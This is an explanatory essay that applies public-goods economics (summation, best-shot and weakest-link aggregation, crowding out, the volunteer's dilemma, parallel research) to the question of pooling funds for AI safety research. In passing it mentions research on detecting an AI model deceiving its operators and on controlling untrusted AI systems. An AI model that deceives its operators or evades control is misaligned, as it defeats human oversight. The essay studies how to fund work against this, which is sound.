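# Best-shot, summation and weakest-link public goods, and the case for pooling AI safety research

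## How separate contributions to a public good combine

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. Several parties often contribute to such a good, and economists classify public goods by how the contributions combine. Under *summation* the contributions add up, under *best-shot* only the largest counts, and under *weakest-link* only the smallest counts. The classification dates from the early 1980s and now bears on who should pay for research into making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Many countries and companies have less reason to share the cost if one excellent research effort could serve the whole world, but one such effort will not be enough if everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

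Suppose five households live on an unlit lane. A street lamp would cost 300 pounds, and each household would give up to 100 pounds to have one. They would gain by buying it together, since they value it at 500 pounds in total, but no household will buy it alone. If four of them split the bill at 75 pounds each, the fifth gets the same light for free. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. If enough households wait for the others to pay, the lane stays dark. The gap between what parties supply separately and what would be best for them jointly is called underprovision. The lamp is a public good whether a council or a private firm puts it up, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry explains, the economic definition has little to do with who provides the good.

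### The three rules

Economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good as a simple sum of what each person put in. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set two other rules beside that one in an article for the journal *Public Choice*. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the efforts of n parties, and F for the amount that everyone ends up enjoying. An aggregation rule is whatever turns the efforts into F. (Hirshleifer's own term was "social composition function", and some later economists write "aggregation technology".) Here are the three rules, applied to efforts of 2, 5 and 9:

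| Aggregation rule | Formula | Result for 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 16 |
| Best-shot | F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 9 |
| Weakest-link | F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 |

The rules also differ in whose extra effort raises the result. Suppose the party at 2 goes up to 3. Under summation the total rises to 17, under weakest-link the result rises to 3, and under best-shot it stays at 9. If the party at 9 goes up to 10 instead, the result rises to 10 under best-shot and stays at 2 under weakest-link. The same increase from the middle party raises the result only under summation.

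The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses city walls to illustrate three ways that separate contributions combine. Under summation, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on all the builders' work taken together. Under weakest-link, the wall varies in height, and the defence is only as good as its lowest point. Under best-shot, there are several walls, and only the highest matters. Varian was thinking of computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators, and he adds that many real systems mix the three rules. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond offers greenhouse gases as an example of summation, since one country's cuts are not sufficient if others go on polluting.

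Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a blog post on behavioural economics, divides the island among four landowners. If three build dikes three metres high and the fourth's is only one metre, a two-metre flood comes in over the low stretch and covers the whole island, including the land of the three who built the higher dikes.

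The island example has a flaw, though. As Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, a worried islander could wall off his own plot. Suppose two owners each hold half of a square island, so that each has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. An owner who distrusts his neighbour can build a further dike across the middle of the island, adding one more side's length. This costs him half as much again at any given height, but the neighbour's neglect no longer matters. The arrangement works but is wasteful, since if the neighbour then protects his own coast, the two will have built five sides of dike where four would have been enough. The objection doesn't challenge the minimum formula, but it narrows the set of goods to which the formula applies, because a good is truly weakest-link only where nobody can buy protection privately. For AI, the question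 is whether a careful country could shield itself from a careless developer abroad.

Hirshleifer had found a smaller fault himself. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a three-page correction, owned up to a "regrettable error" in one diagram, which showed two people's preferences under the weakest-link rule. Once B has contributed more than A, any further effort by B is worth nothing to A. The lines joining outcomes that A ranks equally should therefore run dead straight in that part of the diagram, and Hirshleifer had drawn them with a curve. The argument of the 1983 article stands. The curved lines, he noted, would have been closer to correct for goods somewhere between summation and weakest-link, and he gave a formula for those. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add:

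F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The rule is summation when every weight is 1, and weakest-link when w₁ is 1 and the rest are zero. Weights that decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest give a milder rule, now usually called weaker-link. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 give 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. Reversing the weights gives a better-shot rule, under which the largest contribution has the most weight, and the same efforts give 0.5 + 2.5 + 9 = 12. The extreme rules are easier to reason about, but an argument that holds only for them may not hold in many real cases.

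### AI safety as a global public good

The best-known application of the term to AI comes from the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West. The meeting took place in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The group's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argued that because the risks are global, it is necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good".

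They made three proposals. National safety authorities should agree on how to prepare for emergencies. Before deploying models above certain levels of capability, developers should have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design is safe. And a wide range of governments and philanthropists should fund independent, global research into AI safety and ways of verifying developers' safety claims. The published versions differ on how much money this research should receive. One calls for the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article for the magazine *Noema*, sets the target at a third.

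Before Venice, Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, had applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett, who calls best-shot goods "single best effort". Grace considered a future in which governments lead the development of machines far more capable than people. Grace classed the technical problems of controlling such a machine and giving it the right values, taken in isolation, as "single best effort", along with defending the Earth against asteroids. But Grace put the danger that a government might seize the benefits for its own country under "mutual restraint", Barrett's category for goods that exist only because countries refrain from doing something.

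Other authors had also called AI safety a public good before Venice. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, does so because nobody has to pay to benefit from a system's safe operation and any number of people can benefit. It argues that developers therefore have an incentive to free-ride on one another's work in producing data that makes systems safer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) records that a Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 had the phrase "public good" in its title.

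The label needs some care. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a few high-profile incidents anywhere can create enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits, so all nations and companies have an interest in collaborating on certain safety research. This conclusion about research requires a further step, because the premise concerns what developers do, particularly the worst of them. Research can prevent an incident only if the developer who would have caused it uses the results.

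### Research, practice and payment

"AI safety" covers two different goods. Safety research produces knowledge of how to make AI systems safe. Safety practice is what a developer does with its own systems, including which research results it adopts. If a laboratory publishes a dependable test for whether an AI model is deceiving its operators, anyone can use it, and a second laboratory that discovers the same test a year later adds little, so research of this kind looks like a best-shot good. But if a company skips the test to meet a launch date, the test does not make its model any safer. If that model could do harm far beyond the company's own customers, safety across developers begins to look like a weakest-link good.

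Safety research and safety practice also call for different kinds of contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people must contribute resources from cases in which they must constrain themselves, for example by limiting pollution. Paying for safety research is a contribution of resources. Safety practice can require both, because a developer spends money on testing and may then have to hold back a product that fails.

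Who pays for research is a separate question from where it happens. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines an international Safety Project that would gather researchers in one body with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. Its rationale is that AI safety, being a public good, may be underfunded by default, and that the Project would give many parties somewhere to contribute. The Venice proposal also has many funders, but it spreads the work around the world. Both are cases of pooling, in which several parties pay into shared research, whether in one place or many. A single rich funder could also support groups in twenty countries. "One effort" can therefore mean a single fund or a single laboratory, and an argument against the laboratory does not apply to the fund.

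If AI safety were entirely best-shot, one funder might be enough, because only one effort would need to find the answers. Contributions from fifty other governments would then be more a matter of fairness than of need. The best-shot rule doesn't determine, however, whether anyone will want to make the contribution that counts. If AI safety is weakest-link, no single effort can be enough, whatever its size, because the least careful developer sets the level of safety for everyone. And if research follows one rule and practice another, a plan for sharing the cost of research could meet all its goals and still leave the world at risk.

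### An example with five parties

Varian's notation allows some arithmetic on all this. Party i makes an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit. The aggregation rule turns everyone's efforts into the combined effort F, and the chance of success, P(F), rises with F, though by less and less. Success is worth vᵢ to party i, whose expected payoff is

P(F) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Suppose five parties each value success at 10, and a unit of effort costs 1. Let the chance of success be P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), where F is combined effort and e is about 2.718. The chance is zero with no effort, 63 per cent with one unit of combined effort, 86 per cent with two and 95 per cent with three, because each unit removes about 63 per cent of the remaining chance of failure. Each party's payoff is then 10(1 − e^(−F)) − xᵢ, where xᵢ is its own effort, and the five together receive 50(1 − e^(−F)) minus the sum of their efforts.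 These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of anything about AI.

Suppose the parties spend five units of effort in all. The chance of success depends on the rule and on who does the work:

| Who makes the effort | Summation | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five, 1 unit | 99.3% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| One party, 5 units; the others, none | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% |

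When one party does all the work under best-shot, it ends up with 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, while the four free riders get 9.9 each. If the five share the cost equally, each pays 1 and ends up with 8.9, and the same party can still do all the work. Under weakest-link, sharing the cost of one party's work gains nothing, because the other four also have to contribute effort.

Both rows are based on assumptions about who does what. Predicting what the parties would do requires working out how much effort each would choose, given the choices of the other four, and then how much they would choose if they decided together.

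## Summation: when every contribution adds to the total

Under summation a unit of effort adds the same amount to the total whoever supplies it. Each party can therefore ask whether one more unit from itself would be worth the price. In Varian's notation the unit costs c. It raises the chance of success by P′(F), the slope of P at the current level of effort, and so brings the party a gain of v · P′(F). The slope gets shallower as effort builds up, so a party deciding alone adds effort until

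v · P′(F) = c

This calculation leaves out the gain to everyone else. If n parties with the same costs decided together, they would count all the gains and stop later, at

(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) · P′(F) = c

### Deciding separately and together

In the example with five parties, the chance of success rises with total effort F at the rate e^(−F). A party that values success at 10 and decides alone stops where 10e^(−F) = 1, at a total effort of 2.30 and a 90 per cent chance of success. Five parties deciding together stop where 50e^(−F) = 1, at a total effort of 3.91 and a 98 per cent chance. The underprovision of 1.61 units makes failure five times as likely.

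If the five split the work equally, each ends up with a payoff of 8.54 when they decide separately and 9.02 when they decide together. All of them would gain from an agreement to supply 3.91 in total, or 0.78 each, but each would also have a reason to break it. If one party contributes nothing while the other four keep their word, the chance of success drops only to 95.6 per cent, and that party's payoff rises to 9.56.

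In a Nash equilibrium, where no party gains by changing its own contribution alone, contributions total 2.30 units. The equation doesn't determine how the parties divide that total. One party might supply all of it, or each of the five might supply 0.46 units.

More parties do not help if they are all alike. A newcomer who values success at 10 also wants a total of 2.30, finds that the others have already supplied it, and adds nothing unless they cut back. Meanwhile the best joint effort keeps rising, because more parties benefit from each unit:

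| Number of parties | Total effort, deciding separately | Chance of success | Total effort, deciding together | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 90% | 2.30 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.30 | 90% | 3.91 | 98% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 4.61 | 99% |
| 50 | 2.30 | 90% | 6.21 | 99.8% |

Now suppose that one of the five values success at 20. It wants a total of 3.00, which gives a 95 per cent chance of success. The other four want only 2.30, so they contribute nothing and the first party provides all 3.00. In general, when each unit costs a party the same however much it has already contributed, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes the whole contribution. A newcomer then raises the total only if its ratio is higher than that of every existing party.

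The party that values the good most may also be the wrong one to supply it. If another party could supply effort at 0.8 a unit, the total cost would be lowest if that party did all the work. But with a value of only 10, it would contribute nothing and leave the first party to supply the effort at a higher cost. The first party could solve this by paying the lower-cost party to do the work.

The keen party can do better by moving first. If it announces that it will contribute nothing, and the others believe it, they will supply 2.30 units between them. The keen party then has a 90 per cent chance of something worth 20, for an expected value of 18, compared with 16 if it contributed 3.00 units itself. Varian proves that taking turns never raises the total above what simultaneous choices would produce, and here it lowers the chance of success from 95 to 90 per cent. In this example, a first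 mover would prefer to contribute only if it valued success nearly five times as highly as the others.

Varian proposes fining the party with the lowest costs for everything that failure costs the others, so that it acts as though the whole benefit were its own. With five identical parties, the fine would be 40. The difficulty for AI is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay.

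### When one funder gives more

Suppose a foundation outside the group contributes one unit. The five still want a total of 2.30, so they cut their own effort to 1.30, and the foundation has saved them money without improving the chance of success. Economists call this crowding out. The total rises only when the foundation gives more than 2.30, by which point the five have stopped contributing.

The parties in this example have no budgets. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied contributors who divide a limited income between a public good and their own consumption. They proved the stronger result that moving income from one contributor to another does not change the total, provided that nobody loses more than they were giving. Warr had published the first version of this result, known as the neutrality theorem, three years earlier in *Private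 provision of a public good, independent of income distribution*.

Suppose two countries each have 12 to divide between spending at home and shared research, and each wants to maximise the product of its home spending and the research total. A country does this by making the two amounts equal, so each spends 8 at home and gives 4, and the research total is 8. If 3 moves from one country to the other, leaving them with 15 and 9, they give 7 and 1. The total is still 8, and each still spends 8 at home. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) gives a short proof along these lines. If the research total stays the same, a contributor wants the same home spending as before, so every pound gained goes into research and every pound lost comes out of it. These changes cancel, so the total does stay the same.

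Taxing contributors to pay for the good also leaves the total unchanged. If a treaty required each country to pay 2 into a common research fund, each would cut its voluntary giving from 4 to 2. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this complete crowding out among the results that surprised economists at the time.

Neutrality fails when a transfer changes who contributes. If one country transfers 5 to the other instead of 3, they are left with 17 and 7. The poorer country then contributes nothing, the richer one spends 8.5 on research, and the total rises from 8 to 8.5. Concentrating money can therefore produce more of a public good than spreading it evenly.

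Neutrality also fails when money comes from parties that were giving nothing, and this matters more for pooling. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe one contributor and two free riders who each hand the contributor a dollar. The contributor spends part of the two dollars on the public good. If the increase is worth more than a dollar to each free rider, all three are better off, and this condition is easier to meet when there are more free riders. But no free rider would hand over a dollar alone, so they have to agree to do it together. On this reasoning, a fund for safety research would achieve more by bringing in governments that now pay nothing than by collecting from those that already pay.

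The theorem also assumes that a pound buys the same amount of the good whoever spends it, and that contributors care only about the total. The second assumption has drawn the most criticism. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if this were true, the proportion of people who give would shrink towards zero as the population grew, which doesn't match how people give to charity. Bernheim, in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986), called its implications "untenable". People also give because they want to have contributed themselves. A government may also want to support its universities or have an achievement to point to, in which case it will cut its budget by less than the theorem predicts.

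### Evidence from research funding

Medical research is a fairly close comparison, since many governments pay for knowledge that all of them can use. Kyle, Ridley and Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good*, examined 398 public and charitable funders of research on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases between 2007 and 2014. The US government supplied 59 per cent of the money. In the raw figures, funding by the United States and by others rose together, as one would expect if all funders respond when a disease becomes more urgent.

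To avoid this problem, Kyle and colleagues needed changes in US spending that were unrelated to the diseases, so they used the membership of the congressional committees that set the budget. Research money tends to increase when more members come from states with research-intensive universities, and foreign health ministries have little reason to care who sits on these committees. They estimated that a 10 per cent rise in US funding for a disease led other funders to cut theirs by 2 to 3 per cent the following year. An extra US dollar therefore added about 70 to 80 cents to the world total, whereas it would have added nothing under complete crowding out. When Kyle and colleagues allowed two years for the response instead of one, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

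The missing 20 to 30 cents may also reflect funders moving money to neglected diseases, which still does some good. The funding data cannot separate this from free riding. Brazil spent less on HIV research than on dengue, although HIV did more damage there, perhaps because American money already covered HIV. The three economists, in an article on their study for the economics website VoxEU, quote an official of the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a medical charity, who says that it avoids areas the federal government funds. The charity closed its programme in translational science when the government opened one.

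Public money can also attract private money. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, found that a 10 per cent increase in government-financed research and development in an industry or firm raised privately financed research and development by 5 to 6 per cent. Private research in the same industry abroad also increased. A company may invest more when public research makes its own products easier to develop, while a government that only wants a cure can still leave the work to whoever is already paying. Both companies and governments fund AI safety research, so a large public programme might lead companies to spend more and other governments to spend less.

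A large grant can change the behaviour of the organisation that receives it. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne followed more than 8,000 charities and found that each dollar of government grants displaced about 72 cents of private giving. This happened mainly because charities put less effort into fundraising after receiving a grant. A smaller part of the loss came from donors who decided they had already paid through their taxes. If safety organisations behave the same way, a funder could prevent much of the loss by requiring them to keep seeking other support.

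### How far safety research adds up

The summation model fits safety research to the extent that a second team learns something the first did not. Much of the field is young enough for this to happen. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points to research on controlling AI systems that nobody can fully trust, on testing for dangerous capabilities, and on mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal workings of neural networks. Progress in one of these areas leaves plenty to do in the others, and better interpretability tools can help the people who test models.

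Results that build on one another can also benefit people who did not pay for them. Economists call these benefits spillovers and usually cite them to explain why companies do too little research. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and *Position* (2025), which proposes making leading developers release small versions of their models, applies it to AI safety. Like each of the five parties, a developer that pays for a discovery counts only its own gain, although its rivals gain too.

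Trout adds that a company must spend heavily on basic research before it knows whether anything will come of the work. He expects the shortage to be worst in exploratory research on catastrophic risks. Companies have good reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as chatbots that invent facts, because a more reliable product sells better, but preventing a rare disaster brings no such reward. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues mainly from evidence about research and intangible assets in general, and does not measure the spillovers from safety research. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, though several other explanations would fit that result equally well.

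Developers also don't count the harm their systems do to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason companies may invest too little in reducing harm, and uses the victims of AI-generated intimate images as its example. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which the company that builds a language model may invest too little in safety because the firms that build products on it keep part of the benefit. Sharing research would deal with the spillovers among developers, but it would not make them count the public's losses, so even the five parties' joint optimum is too low if people outside the group are also at risk.

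Duplicated work fits the summation model poorly, because repeating a discovery adds little unless the second team finds that the first was wrong. Secrecy makes duplication much more likely. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that competition and the fear of breaking American antitrust law, even when unfounded, both discourage developers from working together. He proposes legal protection for exchanges of safety methods, partly to avoid redundant work.

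In the running example, suppose the five parties are developers, each with its own system to make safe, and none shares its results. None can free-ride, so each spends 2.30 on its own research. Together they spend 11.5, five times as much as under summation, yet each has only a 90 per cent chance of success. If they shared their results and decided jointly how much to spend, they would spend 3.91 in total and each would have a 98 per cent chance. High total spending on safety is therefore weak evidence that the world has enough safety knowledge.

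Upfront costs create a different problem, because contributions smaller than the cost add up only when somebody pools them. If the computing power for an experiment costs one unit, none of five groups with 0.46 each can run it alone, but they could by pooling their money.

Some work also takes time, however much money is spent on it. Experienced researchers are scarce in the short run, so extra money may raise salaries before it produces more research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds slow learning into a model of a single developer that divides its computing power, or compute, between safety research, capability research and customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. Half of the learning comes from sources such as studying models already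 in use and needs no compute of its own. The other half grows with the square root of the compute allocated to it. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5 to 50 per cent roughly doubles the speed.

Gan assumed these proportions rather than estimating them. Even if they are right, they describe diminishing returns, which are compatible with summation. Five funders who each paid for twice the original amount of compute would together learn as much as one who paid for ten times the original amount, as long as they spent it on the same programme.

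## Best-shot: when one success serves everyone

With a best-shot good, any effort smaller than the largest is wasted, so the cheapest way to reach a given level of the good is for one party to do all the work, ideally the one with the lowest costs.

That party will still do too little if it decides alone. In the running example it stops at 2.30 units of effort, while the five together would want it to supply 3.91, the same figures as under summation. Varian treats the two rules as equivalent when each unit of effort costs a party the same, however much it supplies. In that case, 2.30 units cost no more from one party than from five, so relying on a single provider loses nothing.

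However, the rules can differ in who that provider is. Varian expects the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost to do the work, as under summation, but Cornes and Hartley show that any of several parties may end up as the sole contributor. Suppose one of the five values success at 20 and one of the others is already supplying 2.30 units. Under summation, the keener party would add another 0.7, because raising the chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent is worth 1 to it. Under best-shot, 0.7 units would achieve nothing, so it would have to supply the full 3.00. Like the first mover under summation, it would take over only if it valued success nearly five times as highly as the others. It therefore leaves the work to the less interested party, and the chance of success stays at 90 per cent.

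A party that expects to be left with the work can sometimes do better by paying someone else to do it. In Cornes and Hartley's example, two parties have 8 each, and each wants to maximise its private spending multiplied by the amount of the public good. If the first party is the sole contributor, it gives 4 and scores 4 × 4 = 16, while the other scores 8 × 4 = 32. If the first party instead transfers 4 to the second before either decides what to contribute, the second has 12, gives 6 and scores 6 × 6 = 36. The first keeps 4 and scores 4 × 6 = 24. Both are better off, and the transfer also settles who will provide the good. Similarly, a country that fears having to pay for safety research alone might gain by financing a laboratory in another country.

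### When effort becomes more expensive

To double its effort, a laboratory may have to hire less suitable people or pay more for good ones, so each unit costs more than the last. Suppose each of the five parties gains 1 from every unit of the public good, and x units of effort cost a party x²/2. A little more effort then costs 1 per unit at x = 1 and 5 per unit at x = 5.

Under summation, each of the five parties supplies x = 1 when deciding alone, for a total of 5 units. If they decide together, they count the gain of 5 that each unit brings to the group, so each supplies x = 5, for a total of 25. Under best-shot, one party supplies 1 unit when it decides alone, but the group would like it to supply 5.

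| Aggregation rule | Amount supplied, deciding separately | Amount supplied, deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 5 | 25 |
| Best-shot | 1 | 5 |

Under summation, the five parties can divide the work, so none has to do much of it at a high cost. Under best-shot, one party has to do all the expensive work itself, but all five can still gain by sharing the cost. Five units cost the provider 12.5 and bring it a gain of only 5, so without payment it would lose 7.5 while each of the others gained 5. No party would agree to that. But if each of the other four paid it between 2 and 4, all five would do better than when they decide separately, which leaves the provider 0.5 ahead and each free rider 1 ahead. With an equal split, each party pays 2.5 and ends up 2.5 ahead.

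Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be worse under best-shot than under summation. In the table, the shortfall is four-fifths under both rules because every unit of the good is worth the same. The shortfalls differ when each extra unit of effort achieves less than the last. If the parties in the running example faced the same rising costs, deciding separately would lower the chance of success from 98 to 94 per cent under summation, and from 94 to 83 per cent under best-shot.

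The remedy depends on why costs rise. If a laboratory is short of money, partners can send some. If it is short of experienced researchers, more money may only push up their salaries, and partners would help more by lending staff.

### Waiting for someone else to act

When five parties are equally well placed to do a job that only one of them needs to do, each would prefer to leave it to another. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, models this as a game in which each of n players can do the job at a cost of c or hold back. If at least one does it, every player receives b, and otherwise nobody receives anything. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of drivers who pass a broken traffic signal. A second call to the authorities would be wasted, but if every driver assumes that another will call, nobody does.

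The game has n equilibria in which one player acts and the rest hold back. Diekmann (1993) notes that players can't usually reach one of these without coordination, since nothing tells them whose turn it is. There is also an equilibrium in which all of them behave alike and leave the matter to chance. Let q be the probability that any one player holds back. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who holds back gets b unless all n − 1 others hold back too, so its expected payoff is b(1 − q^(n−1)). Players are willing to leave their choice to chance only if the two options are equally good, which requires

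q^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

In the running example, a lone provider spends 2.3 on effort and secures a 90 per cent chance of something worth 10, so c = 2.3 and b = 9. With five parties, each holds back 71 per cent of the time. There is an 18 per cent chance that nobody does the job, a 37 per cent chance that exactly one party does, and a 45 per cent chance that two or more duplicate the work. Each party's expected payoff is 6.7, no more than it would get by always doing the job itself.

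Adding parties makes it more likely that nobody acts, because each party relies more on the rest. In the example, the chance of inaction is about 7 per cent with two parties and 25 per cent with fifty. In the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), however, inaction became less common in larger groups. Parties hold back partly because they might duplicate someone else's work. An organiser could remove that risk by collecting offers and calling on only one volunteer. In the example, this cuts the chance of inaction among five parties from 18 to 7 per cent, but *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) proves that the chance still grows with group size.

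Governments and AI companies are better placed than the passing drivers because they can talk to one another and see what others are funding. Diekmann (1985) found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. At a summit, governments could choose a provider and agree on how to pay it. Without an agreement on payment, each government still has a reason to argue that another should be the provider.

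Some parties may also want to be the provider. Bergstrom and colleagues distinguish people who will act only if nobody else does from people who would rather do the good deed themselves. A government that wants a famous national laboratory resembles the second group. If several governments feel this way, duplication is a bigger worry than inaction.

### Several attempts at the same answer

In research, a modest team may find what a rich one has missed, whereas the best-shot examples so far have assumed that a smaller effort never succeeds where the largest one fails. Hirshleifer associated the best-shot rule with a single prize of overwhelming importance that anyone's effort has some chance of winning. In that case only the best result counts, and several attempts may be worthwhile because nobody knows in advance which will produce it.

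Suppose that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, whatever happens to the others. All of k attempts fail with probability 0.7ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success | Percentage points added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 51% | 21 |
| 3 | 66% | 15 |
| 4 | 76% | 10 |
| 5 | 83% | 7 |

Only one attempt has to succeed, and each independent attempt multiplies the chance that all of them fail by 0.7. In the running example, 0.36 units of effort have the same effect under summation. Independent attempts at a best-shot result therefore add up just as effort does under summation.

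This makes the case for pooling much stronger. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and costs 2.8, and each of the five parties values success at 10. The first attempt is worth 3.0 to the party that pays for it, so one party may go ahead. A second would be worth only 2.1 to any single party, so nobody pays for it and the chance of success stays at 30 per cent. Together, the five parties value success at 50. A fifth attempt is worth 3.6 to them and a sixth only 2.5, so they would pay for five and have an 83 per cent chance of success. If they split the cost equally, each could expect to gain 5.5. If they decide separately and one pays for an attempt, that party can expect to gain 0.2 and the others 3.0 each.

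Economists first studied parallel research closely in connection with weapons. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended it to the US Air Force when the technical advance sought is large, the best approach is quite uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI safety research plausibly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the work, because an experiment on a small model costs far less than one on the largest systems. Many teams could try out ideas on small models, and a few could test the best ideas on larger ones.

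Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 article, and Scherer (2011) retells its main example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each prototype has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. If no prototype is good, finishing the fighter takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two at once costs more at first but makes a good design more likely, so the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to about 51 months. With three, the expected cost rises to about $91 million and the expected time falls to about 46 months. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

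Scherer objects that Nelson didn't consider trying designs one after another. The air force could build a second prototype only if the first disappointed, and a third only if the second did too. This would cost about $80 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but it would take almost 66 months. Parallel work uses more money to finish sooner, which is more worthwhile when the benefits of success are large. For AI safety, the harm from waiting depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities arrive.

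A mixture of the two approaches often does best. In one of Scherer's calculations, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If all attempts have to start in the same year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If they can be spread over two years and stopped after an early success, the most profitable plan allows for up to 174 attempts and raises that chance to 83 per cent, though the expected time rises from 1 year to 1.4. Adding a third or fourth year increases profits only slightly.

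The atomic bomb project shows how hard it can be to predict which approach will succeed. According to Scherer, American officials at first backed five methods of producing fissile material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941 but proved intractable, and officials cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. One government paid for all five methods, so the example supports trying several approaches but not necessarily having several funders.

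### Attempts that fail together

The 83 per cent in the table depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that every team relies on the same idea, which has an even chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all the teams fail, and if it is right, each has a 60 per cent chance of success. Each team still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the combined chance is now 47 per cent for three teams and 49 per cent for five, and adding more teams cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

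Competition can push teams towards the same idea. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, studied two research teams in a setting where society benefits only from the better result and the winner takes the whole reward. They argue that parallel research "need not imply waste", unless a single project gains more from its size than society gains from variety. They also found that rival teams choose projects that are too similar. A team that tries something unusual makes it more likely that one team will succeed where the other fails. This benefits society, but the team gains nothing when its rival is the one that succeeds.

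Suppose two teams are using a method that has a 30 per cent chance of working and will work for both or for neither. A second method has an independent 15 per cent chance. If one team switched to it, the chance of at least one success would rise from 30 to 40.5 per cent. But if teams that both succeed split the prize, the switching team's expected share would fall from 15 to 12.75 per cent of the prize, so it doesn't switch. A funder that cared only about finding an answer would pay it to do so.

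This tendency has limits. In Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's model in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), neither firms nor society prefer similar projects as such. Dasgupta and Maskin's result assumes that unusual projects are more expensive, and they agree that rivals would choose different projects if doing so cost nothing. Competition can also attract too much total spending. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but that competing firms may duplicate much more than this.

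For AI, the closest evidence on shared failure comes from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), which compares seven alignment techniques, or methods of making AI systems behave as people intend, against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Dung and Mai were interested in using several techniques together as layers of protection. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. The same arithmetic applies to a research programme that needs at least one of its techniques to work.

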